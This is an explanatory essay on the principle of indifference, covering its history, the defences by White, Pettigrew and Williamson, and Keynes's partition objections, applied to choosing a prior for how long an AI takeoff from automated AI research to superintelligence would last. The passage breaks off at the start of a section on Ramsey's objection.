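# Setting a Prior over the Speed of an Unprecedented Technological Transition: The Principle of Indifference and AI Takeoff

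## The principle and the question of takeoff speed

Under the principle of indifference, a person who has no reason to prefer any one of several alternatives assigns each of them the same probability. For example, someone who knows nothing that singles out a face of an ordinary die gives each face a probability of 1/6, and so gives an even number a probability of 3/6. Few people dispute the rule for dice, but it is harder to decide whether it can set a starting probability for an event with no clear precedent, such as AI takeoff, the passage from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether takeoff would last months, years or much longer, and they have no earlier passage of the same kind to check their forecasts against.

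### From Bernoulli's urn to Keynes's name

The idea is older than its name. In *Ars conjectandi* (1713), the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli imagined an urn with known numbers of white and black balls, and argued that each ball was equally likely to be drawn because there was no reason for one to come out more readily than another. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history, describes this as probably the first statement of the rule, although Bernoulli made the point only about the urn. Bernoulli's nephew Daniel came closer to a general principle in 1738, when he argued that two people who face identical risks must value those risks equally, since neither has any reason to expect better luck than the other.

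Pierre-Simon Laplace built the idea into the meaning of probability itself. As Laplace explained in the *Essay on probabilities*, first published in 1814, the method is to reduce events of one kind to a number of equally possible cases, "such as we may be equally undecided about in regard to their existence", and then to count:

probability of an event = number of favourable cases ÷ number of equally possible cases

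Laplace illustrated the principle with a coin thrown twice. There are four equally possible cases (heads then heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, tails then tails), and three of them contain at least one head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. The hard part is judging that the cases are equally possible, which Laplace called "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". Someone who instead treated two heads, one head and no heads as three equally possible cases would get 2/3.

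The German logician Johannes von Kries named the rule the principle of insufficient reason in 1886. John Maynard Keynes, who knew it as the principle of non-sufficient reason, found that name clumsy and renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). His chapter on the subject, *The Principle of Indifference* (1978 in the modern edition), opens by crediting Bernoulli with the rule. In Keynes's formulation, if we know of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, then the alternatives are equally probable relative to that knowledge. Keynes then argued that the rule in this form leads to contradictions.

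The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that the phrase "no known reason" covers two different situations. A person may have no evidence about the alternatives, or may have evidence that bears equally on each. The die is a case of balanced evidence, because we know its shape and how dice have behaved for centuries. Complete absence of evidence is much rarer, and according to the entry it probably never arises outside artificial examples. Takeoff does not fit either description well, because there is a good deal of evidence about AI progress and no obvious symmetry in it.

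### Credences, priors and Bayes' rule

Probabilities of this kind describe what a person believes. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Credences ought to obey the ordinary laws of probability, and those laws constrain how they fit together: if the chance of rain is 0.3, the chance of no rain is 0.7. But the laws do not supply the 0.3. The principle of indifference is one proposal for filling that gap, and it comes from outside the standard mathematics. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, notes that ordinary probability theory contains no rigorous version of it, only a rule of thumb with a history of apparent paradoxes. (Swanson's book constructs a system of logic in which the principle does have an exact form.)

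To apply the rule a person needs a partition, which is a list of alternatives of which exactly one is true. The six faces of a die form a partition, and so do "six" and "not six". The credences that someone spreads over a partition before taking a given body of evidence into account are that person's prior. Bayes' rule then tells the person how to revise the prior once the evidence E comes in. For a hypothesis H,

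P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose a bag holds an ordinary die and a trick die that has a six on three of its faces. Someone draws one of the two without looking and, by the principle of indifference, gives each a prior of 1/2. The die comes up six. A six has probability 1/2 on the trick die and 1/6 on the ordinary one, so the new credence that this is the trick die is

(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6) = 3/4

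The same calculation is quicker in odds. A six is three times as probable on the trick die as on the ordinary die. Multiplying odds of 1 to 1 by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, gives odds of 3 to 1.

A less suspicious person might start with a prior of 1/10 for the trick die, and the same throw would raise their credence only to 1/4. The two people would still disagree widely after one throw. After twenty throws with ten sixes, their different priors would hardly matter, because the person who started at 1/2 would be at about 99.7% and the person who started at 1/10 at about 97.5%.

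### What takeoff speed measures

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls this the classic definition but complains that both endpoints are hard to define. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Because the starting points differ, the same course of events could count as a takeoff of several years by the report's definition and a few months by Bostrom's.

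Speed can also mean the rate of growth at a given moment. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the findings of four researchers who had spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and outsiders cannot judge how solid the estimate is because Anthropic redacted the most important data.

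The speed of progress at one moment does not by itself determine how long a transition takes. If moving from one milestone to the next would have taken ten years at the old pace, it takes five at a steady double pace. If the pace instead starts at double and doubles again at the end of each year, the first year brings two old years' worth of progress, the second brings four, and the remaining four take six months, for a total of two and a half years. An observer in the first year would measure the same speed in both cases.

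Other forecasters count how many years of ordinary progress fit into one calendar year. The research group Forethought models a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software so fast that progress accelerates without extra computing hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the model gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress fit into one year or less, and about 20% that at least ten years do. For a period of four months or less, these probabilities fall to about 40% and 10%.

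Cotra prefers to apply this yardstick to physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, and to ask what happens there once AI can do all the intellectual work. On the "fast" view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the "slow" view, the feedback also has to pass through factories and chip production, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. "Slow" can therefore describe something much faster than any recorded technological change. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of extreme AI risk expect no takeoff at all, so two people who both say "slow" may disagree more than they realise. The difference matters in practice because a country whose six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons could probably impose its will on the rest, whereas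 a modest gain in the pace of research would not pose that threat.

Because the measures differ, let T be the time from AI that can fully automate AI research to AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. These endpoints are close to two milestones in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes all human researchers obsolete in AI research. The second is artificial superintelligence, a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier forecast by members of the same team, adds a milestone between the two, an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research, and estimates each gap separately.

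This worked example also assumes that T lies between one month and ten years (1 to 120 months), a range nobody has established. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations T is only months, while in others the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available, which might take longer than ten years.

### When a takeoff begins and how fast it runs

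T measures how long a takeoff lasts, not when it begins. A takeoff could begin in 2027 and last eight years, or begin in 2045 and last six weeks. Forecasters use "timelines" for the question of when some milestone arrives, which is easy to confuse with the question of how long takeoff lasts, partly because people mean so many things by "timelines". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six meanings, including the time until a system with a particular capability exists, until AI has some effect on the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

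Some forecasts explicitly separate the question of when takeoff begins from the question of how long it lasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from February, forecasts only the arrival of automated AI research, not T, the time from then to superintelligence. By November, the expected start had moved much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's findings at Anthropic by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the most bullish member of their group had given a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. On its own, this change in when T is expected to begin leaves open whether T is three months or seven years.

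The two questions are still related, because the same evidence can bear on both. An AI that already speeds up AI research a great deal might bring the start forward and also shorten the takeoff that follows. The questions are also linked by definitions. Cotra observes that people who expect artificial general intelligence within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind, and a milder starting point makes the takeoff look longer. With T, the starting point is fixed, so an early date cannot lengthen the duration in this way.

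### A prior without a stock of frequencies

The choice of prior matters little for most practical forecasts. An insurer estimating the chance that a new driver will have an accident this year looks up how often other drivers of the same age in the same region had one. Those drivers form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a frequency for it. With thousands of drivers on file, an insurer who began with a foolish prior would set nearly the same premium as one who began with a sensible prior, just as the two people with the die nearly agreed after twenty throws.

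No transition from automated AI research to superintelligence has taken place, and nobody will be able to observe the whole of T until the first one is over, which is too late to help anyone prepare for it. Until then, the evidence is indirect and consists of models, analogies and present rates of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, called its model the best available of how AI might automate AI research, but he trusted it less about takeoff speeds than about timelines. With so little evidence, a person's conclusion will stay close to their prior, as it would for the two people with the die after one throw or none.

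The principle of indifference seems to apply here. We can partition the range of T into three speeds, exactly one of which is true: "fast" is less than one year, "moderate" is from one year up to three, and "slow" is from three years to ten. Suppose somebody reads the arguments on all sides and finds no reason to rank the three. Laplace described much the same position, in which we know that one of three or more events must occur and have no reason to expect one of them rather than the others. Each speed then gets a probability of 1/3, so T has a one-in-three chance of being under a year and a two-in-three chance of being under three years.

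These numbers are plausible. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, adjusted the output of a detailed simulation (26% and 43%) by judgement and put the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three. Those figures are close to one third and two thirds, though the matching figures for T would be at least as high, because Lifland's forecast starts counting earlier than T does. The resemblance may not support the thirds, because it depends on having set the cutoffs at one year and three years, which the principle does not determine. If "fast" had meant less than three months, the same reasoning would have given one third to that. Keynes's objections begin from this kind of freedom in choosing the list of possibilities. Yet a person who rejects the thirds still needs some prior for T, and has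 no past takeoffs to base it on.

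## Why equal ignorance might call for equal probabilities

Someone who has no reason to rank the three speeds might still put 60% on fast, 30% on moderate and 10% on slow. Defenders of the principle of indifference agree that this is a mistake, but they disagree about why. One view is that the person favors some speeds more strongly than the evidence supports. Another is that the person risks a larger error, or a larger loss, than necessary.

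### Symmetrical evidence

Roger White gave the most direct argument in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). He calls two propositions evidentially symmetrical for a person if that person's evidence supports neither more than the other. In that case, he holds, the person should have equal credence in both. Credences ought to follow the evidence, so extra confidence in a fast takeoff would be unsupported.

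A critic can answer that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one opinion. It would follow that if symmetrical evidence permits a lean towards a fast takeoff, it equally permits a lean towards a slow one, and two people with identical evidence could reasonably hold opposite opinions. Some philosophers accept this consequence. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Richard Pettigrew (2021) describes a six-year-old godson who followed the 2020 American presidential election knowing little more than the three candidates' names, and who was sometimes more confident in one candidate and sometimes in another. Pettigrew considers each of these responses rational, whereas White's principle implies that none of them is.

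Stating the principle in terms of evidence also removes an old suspicion of circularity. Laplace's "equally possible" can seem to mean "equally probable", which would make his definition of probability presuppose what it defines. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), which defends Laplace's theory, takes equally possible cases to be those for which we have equal evidence, and uses this to explain biased coins. Suppose a machine can launch a coin at ten different velocities, starting heads up or tails up, which makes twenty possible tosses. If the coin is symmetrical, turning it over before a toss reverses the result, so ten tosses land heads and ten land tails. If it is biased towards heads, at least one velocity gives heads whichever way up the coin starts, so at least eleven tosses land heads. Each toss still has a probability of 1/20, but heads and tails have unequal probabilities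 because they are not symmetrical.

White makes a similar diagnosis of the best-known problem with the principle, which is that different partitions give different answers. White's example is a square of unknown size, but the three speeds also work. Suppose a person judges that fast and not fast are symmetrical, and also that fast, moderate and slow are symmetrical. "Not fast" means "moderate or slow", so the evidence supports moderate and "moderate or slow" each exactly as much as it supports fast. It therefore supports moderate exactly as much as "moderate or slow". That is absurd if slow is possible, because "moderate or slow" is true whenever moderate is true and also when slow is true. This reasoning does not use probabilities, so the error must lie in at least one of the two judgements of symmetry and not in the principle of indifference.

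A critic might answer that White's reply saves the principle but leaves it of little use. If people misjudge symmetry this easily, then someone who judges fast, moderate and slow takeoff to be symmetrical has little reason to trust that judgement, and White's argument does not show which of the two judgements they should give up.

The argument also assumes that if the evidence favours neither of two propositions, it supports them equally. It may instead be too mixed to compare. The help that AI already gives to AI research points towards a fast takeoff, and the time it takes to build chip factories points towards a slow one. Suppose a forecaster cannot say which consideration is weightier. A slightly faster pace of research would strengthen the case for fast, and the forecaster might still be unable to say. If the two cases had been exactly equal before, that small addition would have tipped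 the balance. (White has a separate argument, about a coin, against meeting such cases with a range of credences.)

Swanson replaces the judgement of symmetry with a formal condition. In Swanson's inductive logic, nine rules of inference yield probabilities from the logical relations between sentences. The principle of indifference concerns permutations of the signature, which is the list of names, predicates and other non-logical symbols used to state a problem. The idea is that if exchanging two names throughout leaves the stated information unchanged, that information gives no reason to treat them differently. Someone who knows only that takeoff has one of three speeds, labelled "fast", "moderate" and "slow", can exchange the labels without changing that information. Adding the premises that fast means under 12 months and moderate means 12 to 36 months breaks this symmetry, because exchanging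 the labels would then change the premises. The idea therefore yields a probability of one third for each speed only when the premises leave out these durations.

### Accuracy in the worst case

Pettigrew's 2016 argument starts from accuracy. Pettigrew (2018) explains in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* that an argument of this type combines a measure of inaccuracy, a rule for choosing between options, and a theorem that shows which credences the rule selects. Pettigrew settled on the Brier score as the measure. It is the sum, over all the alternatives, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth (1 if the alternative is true, 0 if it is false). A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower scores are better.

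| True speed | Score of credences 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Score of credences 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Slow | 0.67 | 1.26 |

If slow is true, for instance, the unequal credences score 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.9² = 1.26.

Pettigrew's rule, as summarised in *Accuracy-First Epistemology without Additivity*, counts credences as irrational if some alternative credences have a lower worst-case inaccuracy. The unequal credences fail, since their worst score is 1.26 and the worst score of equal credences is 0.67. Every other unequal set fails too. If the credences are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the score when alternative i is true is

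1 − 2pᵢ + (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

The score is worst when the true alternative has the smallest credence. If the credences add up to 1, the smallest is at most 1/3 and the sum of the squares is at least 1/3. The worst score is therefore at least 1 − 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and only equal credences achieve it. Pettigrew writes in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* that people who violate the principle risk greater inaccuracy than they need to.

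The argument depends on the worst-case rule. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) points out that Pettigrew used different decision rules to argue for different requirements on credence, and weaker rules would not support this one. The unequal credences score better than the equal ones if fast is true, so a rule that rejects credences only when some alternative scores better in every case would not reject them. Expected accuracy would not help either. Judging by their own credences, a person with the unequal credences expects a score of 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.54 from keeping them and 0.67 from switching. Averaging the three cases equally favours equal credences, by 0.67 to 0.79, but this assumes the equal weights that the argument was supposed to establish.

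According to *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017), Pettigrew offered no argument for the worst-case rule and suggested that the conservatism behind it was a "normative bedrock". Pettigrew has since abandoned that view. In his newer example, depending on how the world is, one option is worth either 1 or very slightly more, and the other is worth either very slightly less than 1 or 1,000. The worst-case rule requires choosing the first option, and Pettigrew concludes that this much caution is "certainly not mandatory".

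In its place, Pettigrew lets people choose how much weight to give the best case, the second-best case and so on down to the worst. With two alternatives, a person who puts weight 3/4 on the best case and 1/4 on the worst may have credence 3/4 in either alternative and 1/4 in the other. For the three speeds, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 permit credences of 60%, 30% and 10% in any order, which the 2016 argument ruled out. A person with these weights could put 60% on fast and 10% on slow, or the reverse.

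The argument still works in a weaker form that requires only moderate caution. Anyone who gives the worse cases at least as much weight as the better ones, say 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from best to worst, arrives at equal credences. But Pettigrew, following the philosopher William James, thinks that people may reasonably differ in how they weigh gaining truths against avoiding errors. If that is right, the argument explains why a cautious person would give each possibility a credence of one third, but it gives a bolder person no reason to do so. The argument also does not depend on how AI develops.

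Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, adds that the credences Pettigrew's argument required make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose we draw two balls from an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. Equal credences over the four possible sequences give each a probability of 1/4. If the first ball is black, two equally probable sequences remain, so the probability that the second is black is still 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 even after 99 black balls in a row. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, concedes that such priors prevent learning, and still permits them but no longer requires them.

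### Maximum entropy and avoidable loss

Forecasters of takeoff have some evidence, and equal credences may conflict with it. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957, extends indifference to such cases. Entropy measures how evenly credences spread over a partition:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ... + pₙ log pₙ)

With logarithms to base 2, credences of one third each have an entropy of 1.58, credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.30, and certainty has an entropy of 0. Under the maximum entropy principle, a person rules out credences that conflict with the evidence and adopts whichever of the rest has the highest entropy. Without any constraint, those are equal credences. If the evidence established only that a fast takeoff had a 50% chance, the person would assign 50% to fast and 25% to each of the other two possibilities.

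The philosopher Jon Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, derives this principle from caution about losses. Williamson imagines a person who does not yet know what decisions they will face, and makes four assumptions about what their credences might cost them:

- Full belief in a truth costs nothing.
- The loss grows as credence in the truth falls.
- The loss on a proposition depends only on the credence in that proposition.
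- Losses on independent matters add up.

Together these imply that the loss is −k log(credence in the truth), for some positive constant k. With natural logarithms and k = 1, equal thirds lose 1.10 whichever speed is true, while the unequal credences lose 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30. Williamson then finds the worst expected loss across every assignment of chances that the evidence allows. A theorem by Landes and Williamson shows that the credences that minimise this worst-case loss are those with the greatest entropy, on a generalised measure that covers every way of grouping the possibilities.

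In a medical example of the principle, a patient has a 0.7 chance of having a certain genetic profile, and patients with the profile have a 0.8 chance of surviving their cancer. The patient has no information about survival without the profile, so the overall chance of survival lies between 0.56 and 0.86. Maximum entropy sets the unknown chance of survival without the profile to 1/2, which gives 0.71 overall. Williamson suggests that the doctor might have reason to adopt roughly that figure. The patient might do better to believe 0.86, because confidence in survival can itself improve the chance of surviving.

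Williamson defends a stronger version of indifference than White's. It requires equal credences whenever they are compatible with the evidence, even if the evidence is lopsided. Suppose a forecaster could establish only that the chance of a fast takeoff was between 0.3 and 0.9. Most of that range lies above one third, but it includes one third, so the forecaster would still have to assign each of the three speeds a credence of one third. White's principle does not require this, because the evidence is not symmetrical.

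The same mathematics works if "loss" means inaccuracy, but Williamson rejects that reading. If seeking the truth only requires beliefs to fit the evidence, then someone with no evidence may have any credences, and accuracy is no reason to assign a credence of one third to each possibility. Williamson's reason for indifference is practical, and he takes the principle to go well beyond the evidence. White holds that the evidence itself calls for equal credences, so the two defend similar rules for incompatible reasons.

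A practical defence of equal probabilities must account for the actual losses from error. Williamson's scoring gives the basic possibilities equal importance in advance, but the stakes in takeoff may be less even. A government that gave too little credence to a takeoff of months might lose its only chance to prepare, while one that gave too little to a takeoff of eight years might only have rushed its preparations. If errors about fast takeoff were three times as bad as equal errors about the other speeds, minimising the worst-case loss would put about 59% on fast and about 20.5% on each of the others.

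A natural response is that stakes should affect decisions rather than credences, since a government can think a fast takeoff unlikely and still prepare for it. But that is equally a reason not to base credences on caution. Someone who keeps their fears about a fast takeoff out of their credences has no obvious reason to let a general fear of loss make those credences equal.

### The list of alternatives

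The arguments from accuracy and entropy both start from a complete list of possibilities. Williamson assumes a finite set of basic possibilities, the most specific the person can express. Pettigrew's earlier argument was likewise for spreading credence equally over the most fine-grained partition that a person's concepts allow.

The results depend on how the alternatives are listed. If they are just fast and not fast, credences of 1/2 and 1/2 have a Brier score of 0.5 whichever is true. Credences of 1/3 and 2/3, which follow from the three-way partition, can score as badly as 0.89, so the standard that favored one third for fast now favors one half. If the list instead contains the 119 one-month intervals between 1 month and 120 months, fast covers 11 of them and gets about 9%. The theorems are equally valid for each list, so they give no reason to prefer 50%, 33% or 9%. There is no finest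 partition to use instead, because T can take any value in its range. The range could be divided into days, or into intervals that lengthen as T increases, and the lengthening intervals would give yet another answer.

Pettigrew found a related conflict that arises even without credences. Consider three bets on takeoff:

| Bet | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 2 |
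| C | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Bet A is better than bet B, since it never pays less and pays more if takeoff is moderate. Suppose a person in complete ignorance cares only about how many possibilities carry each payoff, not which ones. Then A and C are equally good. Suppose also that merging two possibilities on which a bet pays the same makes no difference to how good the bet is. Merging moderate and slow leaves B and C each with one possibility that pays 10 and one that pays 2, so B and C are equally good as well. It follows that A is no better than B, which is false.

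Pettigrew keeps the symmetry between possibilities but drops the assumption that merging them makes no difference. A forecaster who agrees must decide how finely to divide T before using any symmetry argument, and Keynes directed his objections at that decision.

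## Dividing the possibilities: Keynes's objections and his repaired rule

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, begins with a book whose colour we do not know. The proposition "this book is red" is either true or false, and we have no reason to favour either answer, so the principle of indifference gives it a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, "this book is black" and "this book is blue" each have a probability of 1/2. At most one of these propositions can be true, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.5.

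The logician Stanley Jevons had reasoned this way. He gave the proposition "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" a probability of 1/2 because he thought nobody could reasonably give it any other. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given 1/2 to the proposition that the coefficient is a perfect cube.

Keynes rejected the defence that we know something relevant about the book because it cannot have two colours at once. He argued that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book, and that a principle which applied only when we knew nothing about either would have no practical use. We also cannot count the rival colours and divide the probability among them, since any proposition has infinitely many rivals. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* add that colours form a continuous spectrum, with wavelengths from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so any list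 of colours could be divided more finely.

If we know nothing about an object, the careless rule also assigns a probability of 1/2 to both "this is red" and "this is a red book". Since every red book is red, these equal probabilities imply that if the object is red, it is certain to be a book.

In Swanson's inductive logic, the argument for 1/2 fails. The problem as stated contains one name, for the book, and one predicate, for being red. There is no second name or predicate to exchange, so there is no symmetry to which the principle could apply, and the principle is consistent with any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

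### The man from the British Isles

Keynes's next example produces the same kind of contradiction without a negation like "not red", which covers much more than "red". Suppose we know nothing about the areas or populations of the world's countries. By the principle of indifference, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is therefore twice as likely to live in the British Isles, which consist of Great Britain and Ireland, as in France. But if we had started with "the British Isles" and "France", the principle would have made those two equally likely. If these are the only places he could live, the probability that he lives in France is 1/3 when Great Britain and Ireland are listed separately and 1/2 when they are listed together.

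Keynes thought it implausible that the British Isles are more likely because they have two parts. We can't infer how many people live in a place from the number of names we happen to know for its parts.

The forum post *On Having No Clue* makes the same argument with letters (A and B get 1/2 each until A splits into A1 and A2). One commenter pointed out that if the number of known parts counted, familiar options would always gain, because we can name more parts of what we know well. A person could push the probability of any new theory of the universe towards zero by cutting the old theories into enough fragments. Similarly, a forecaster who had read twenty detailed scenarios of slow takeoff and one of fast takeoff would become confident of a slow takeoff just because of what they had read.

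Another commenter denied that there was any contradiction, because splitting A adds information. Suppose you are about to see one of three recordings: a coin landing tails, a coin landing heads twice, or a coin landing heads and then tails. If all you know is that there are three recordings, giving each a probability of 1/3 seems reasonable. If instead you are watching someone toss a real coin, and toss it again only after heads, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This reply works well when we know how the outcomes arise. It helps less with the man, because learning that the British Isles contain Ireland doesn't tell us how people came to live there, and we know even less about the process that would determine the speed of takeoff.

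Robert (2010), in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, agrees that refining the list of alternatives makes equal probabilities inconsistent. He finds that the debate has little appeal now, because statisticians treat priors as reference tools for handling data and no longer as expressions of truth. That approach suits someone who has data, but a person setting a prior for T has no record of earlier takeoffs, so any arbitrariness in the prior is likely to survive into the conclusion.

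### Keynes's repair

Keynes kept the principle. He thought it was sound as a negative test, ruling out equal probability whenever we have any ground for discriminating between two propositions. It lacked a sufficient condition for equal probability, which he tried to supply. The result differs enough from the original that Odegard (2010), in *Ignorance and Equiprobability*, distinguishes three principles under the one name Keynes used, the first of them Bernoulli's.

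Keynes's repair begins with the phrase "no known reason". We always know of some difference between two alternatives, or we could not tell them apart. When we draw from an urn of black and white balls, we know that the balls differ in colour, but we don't treat this as a reason to expect one colour more than the other. If we draw with a magnet and know that the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, the difference does give us a reason to expect black. So before we can apply the principle, we must judge that the known differences between the alternatives are irrelevant. Keynes remarked that he knew of no discussion of probability that had asked how we make this judgement.

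He defined irrelevance in terms of probability. If h is what we already know, then a further piece of evidence e is irrelevant to a conclusion x when

P(x given h and e) = P(x given h)

Keynes preferred a stricter definition, on which e is irrelevant to x only if neither e nor anything we can infer with its help would change the probability of x. The difference matters when evidence is mixed. For example, a news report might say that AI has doubled the pace of AI research and that the next generation of chip factories will open two years late. The two halves might cancel out, leaving a forecaster's probability of a fast takeoff unchanged. The report is then irrelevant on the simple definition, although each half is plainly relevant by itself. On the strict definition, someone whose considerations happen to balance still has relevant evidence and has to ask whether it is symmetrical.

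Keynes's repaired rule requires every relevant piece of evidence about one alternative to have a counterpart about the other. If we know that one ball is iron, and this is relevant to whether we will draw it, we must also know that the other ball is iron. The evidence includes what we know from understanding the words. Two alternatives called *a* and *b* may look symmetrical until we learn that *a* stands for Socrates and *b* for somebody else.

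Keynes's last condition deals with the book and the British Isles. The alternatives must be of the same form, and none of them may be divisible. An alternative is divisible if our knowledge lets us split it into two others that

- have the same form as the original and together cover it,
- cannot both be true, and
- are both possible on the evidence.

The principle does not apply to "he lives in the British Isles", because this splits into "he lives in Great Britain" and "he lives in Ireland". It does not apply to "this book is not red" either. The clearest explanation is from Broad (1922), who wrote in his review of Keynes's book for *Mind* that "red" and "not red" are not of the same form, because non-red is not a colour.

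We can still calculate probabilities if the alternatives divide into a definite number of indivisible parts that the evidence does not distinguish. "Six" and "not six" are a bad pair for an ordinary die, but "not six" splits into five indivisible faces, so its probability is 5/6. For the man, Keynes suggested defining "country" so that one country cannot include two, which makes him as likely to live in one as in another. This removes the contradiction, but the probabilities then depend a good deal on the definition. Broad divides Great Britain into England, Scotland and so on. If England, Scotland and Wales count as countries, the probability that the man lives in France drops from 1/3 to 1/5, although we have learned nothing about where anyone lives.

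The repair is also in some tension with the objection that led to it. Keynes had thought it implausible that the number of parts we can name is evidence about where a man lives, but in defending the new condition he called a difference in the number of parts "a relevant fact". The two remarks are compatible if the difference is only a reason not to judge the alternatives equally probable, and not a reason to think either more probable. Keynes could think this because he believed that two probabilities may be neither equal nor unequal.

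### How much rests on judgment

The repaired principle still gives no way to decide which evidence is relevant, as Keynes accepted. In deduction, we must sometimes simply see that a conclusion follows from a premise, and he thought we can sometimes see in the same way that a conclusion partly follows. Broad agreed that no one can give rules for judging irrelevance. On this view, the principle works rather like trigonometry, to which Keynes compared logical systems in general. It takes us from things we can observe directly to things we cannot.

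An example of Swanson's shows how easily we can make one of these judgments without noticing. A single trial must either succeed or fail, and exchanging the words "success" and "failure" changes nothing in that description, so each has a probability of 1/2. If we add the premise that success is good, the exchange turns it into the premise that failure is good, so the symmetry is lost and 1/2 no longer follows. Most people will feel that the goodness of success has no bearing on whether it happens. Swanson recovers 1/2 by adding the premise that whether the trial succeeds is independent of whether success is good. So even in a fully formal system, someone has to supply the judgment of irrelevance as a premise.

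*On Having No Clue* claims that this is circular, because justifying one way of dividing the possibilities would require a reason to think its parts equally likely, which is what the principle was supposed to give us. The charge has some force against Keynes, who defined irrelevance in terms of probabilities. But we can often judge that something is irrelevant before we have any number in mind. For example, we can see that the date stamped on a coin makes no difference to how it lands without first deciding how probable heads is. The principle needs such judgments as an extra input, and it is only as reliable as they are.

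### Lists of takeoff speeds

Below is the probability of "fast" (T under one year) when the options on each of several lists are equally probable, along with how well each list meets the conditions of form and indivisibility. In the fourth list, "days" means under a week, "weeks" a week to a month, and "months" a month to a year. "Days" and "weeks" fall below the one-month minimum assumed for T.

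| List | Probability of "fast" | Same form? | Indivisible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast; not fast | 1/2 | No | No |
| Fast; slow, meaning a year or more | 1/2 | Yes | No |
| Fast; moderate; slow | 1/3 | Yes | No |
| Days; weeks; months; moderate; slow | 3/5 | Yes | No |
| Each of the 119 months from 1 to 120 | 11/119 | Yes | Yes, if only whole months count |

"Not fast" has the same defect as "not red" because it does not name a speed. Redefining "slow" as a year or more fixes this, since both alternatives are now ranges of T. But each range contains smaller ranges. "Under a year" splits into "under six months" and "six months to a year", which have the same form, exclude each other and are both possible. Every alternative in the next two lists can be split in the same way. Dividing "fast" more finely raises its probability from 1/3 to 3/5, while dividing "slow" into its seven separate years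 instead would have lowered the probability of "fast" to 1/9.

The alternatives on these lists also seem to differ in relevant ways. New chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff that finishes within a year must rely mostly on the factories that exist when it starts, while one that lasts eight years can also use new ones. This looks much more like the difference between iron and tin than like a difference in the dates on coins. Even the list of single months has this problem, because a takeoff that ends in the third month differs in the same way from one that ends in the hundredth.

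A forecaster might fairly answer that a prior comes before the evidence, so facts about factories should be used only when updating. That may restore the symmetry of the evidence, but the alternatives are still divisible. Anyone who understands "under a year" knows that it includes "under six months", and Keynes did not allow us to set aside what we know from the meaning of an alternative.

### Ramsey's objection

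The last list in the table uses a method Keynes proposed for a point that lies somewhere on a line. He divided the line into equal intervals of a fixed length and took as his alternatives "the point lies in the first interval", "the point lies in the second interval" and so on. None of these can be split into alternatives of the same form, because half an interval is shorter than the fixed length, so he thought the principle of indifference could safely be applied to them. Applied to T, the method gives a fast takeoff a probability of about 9%.

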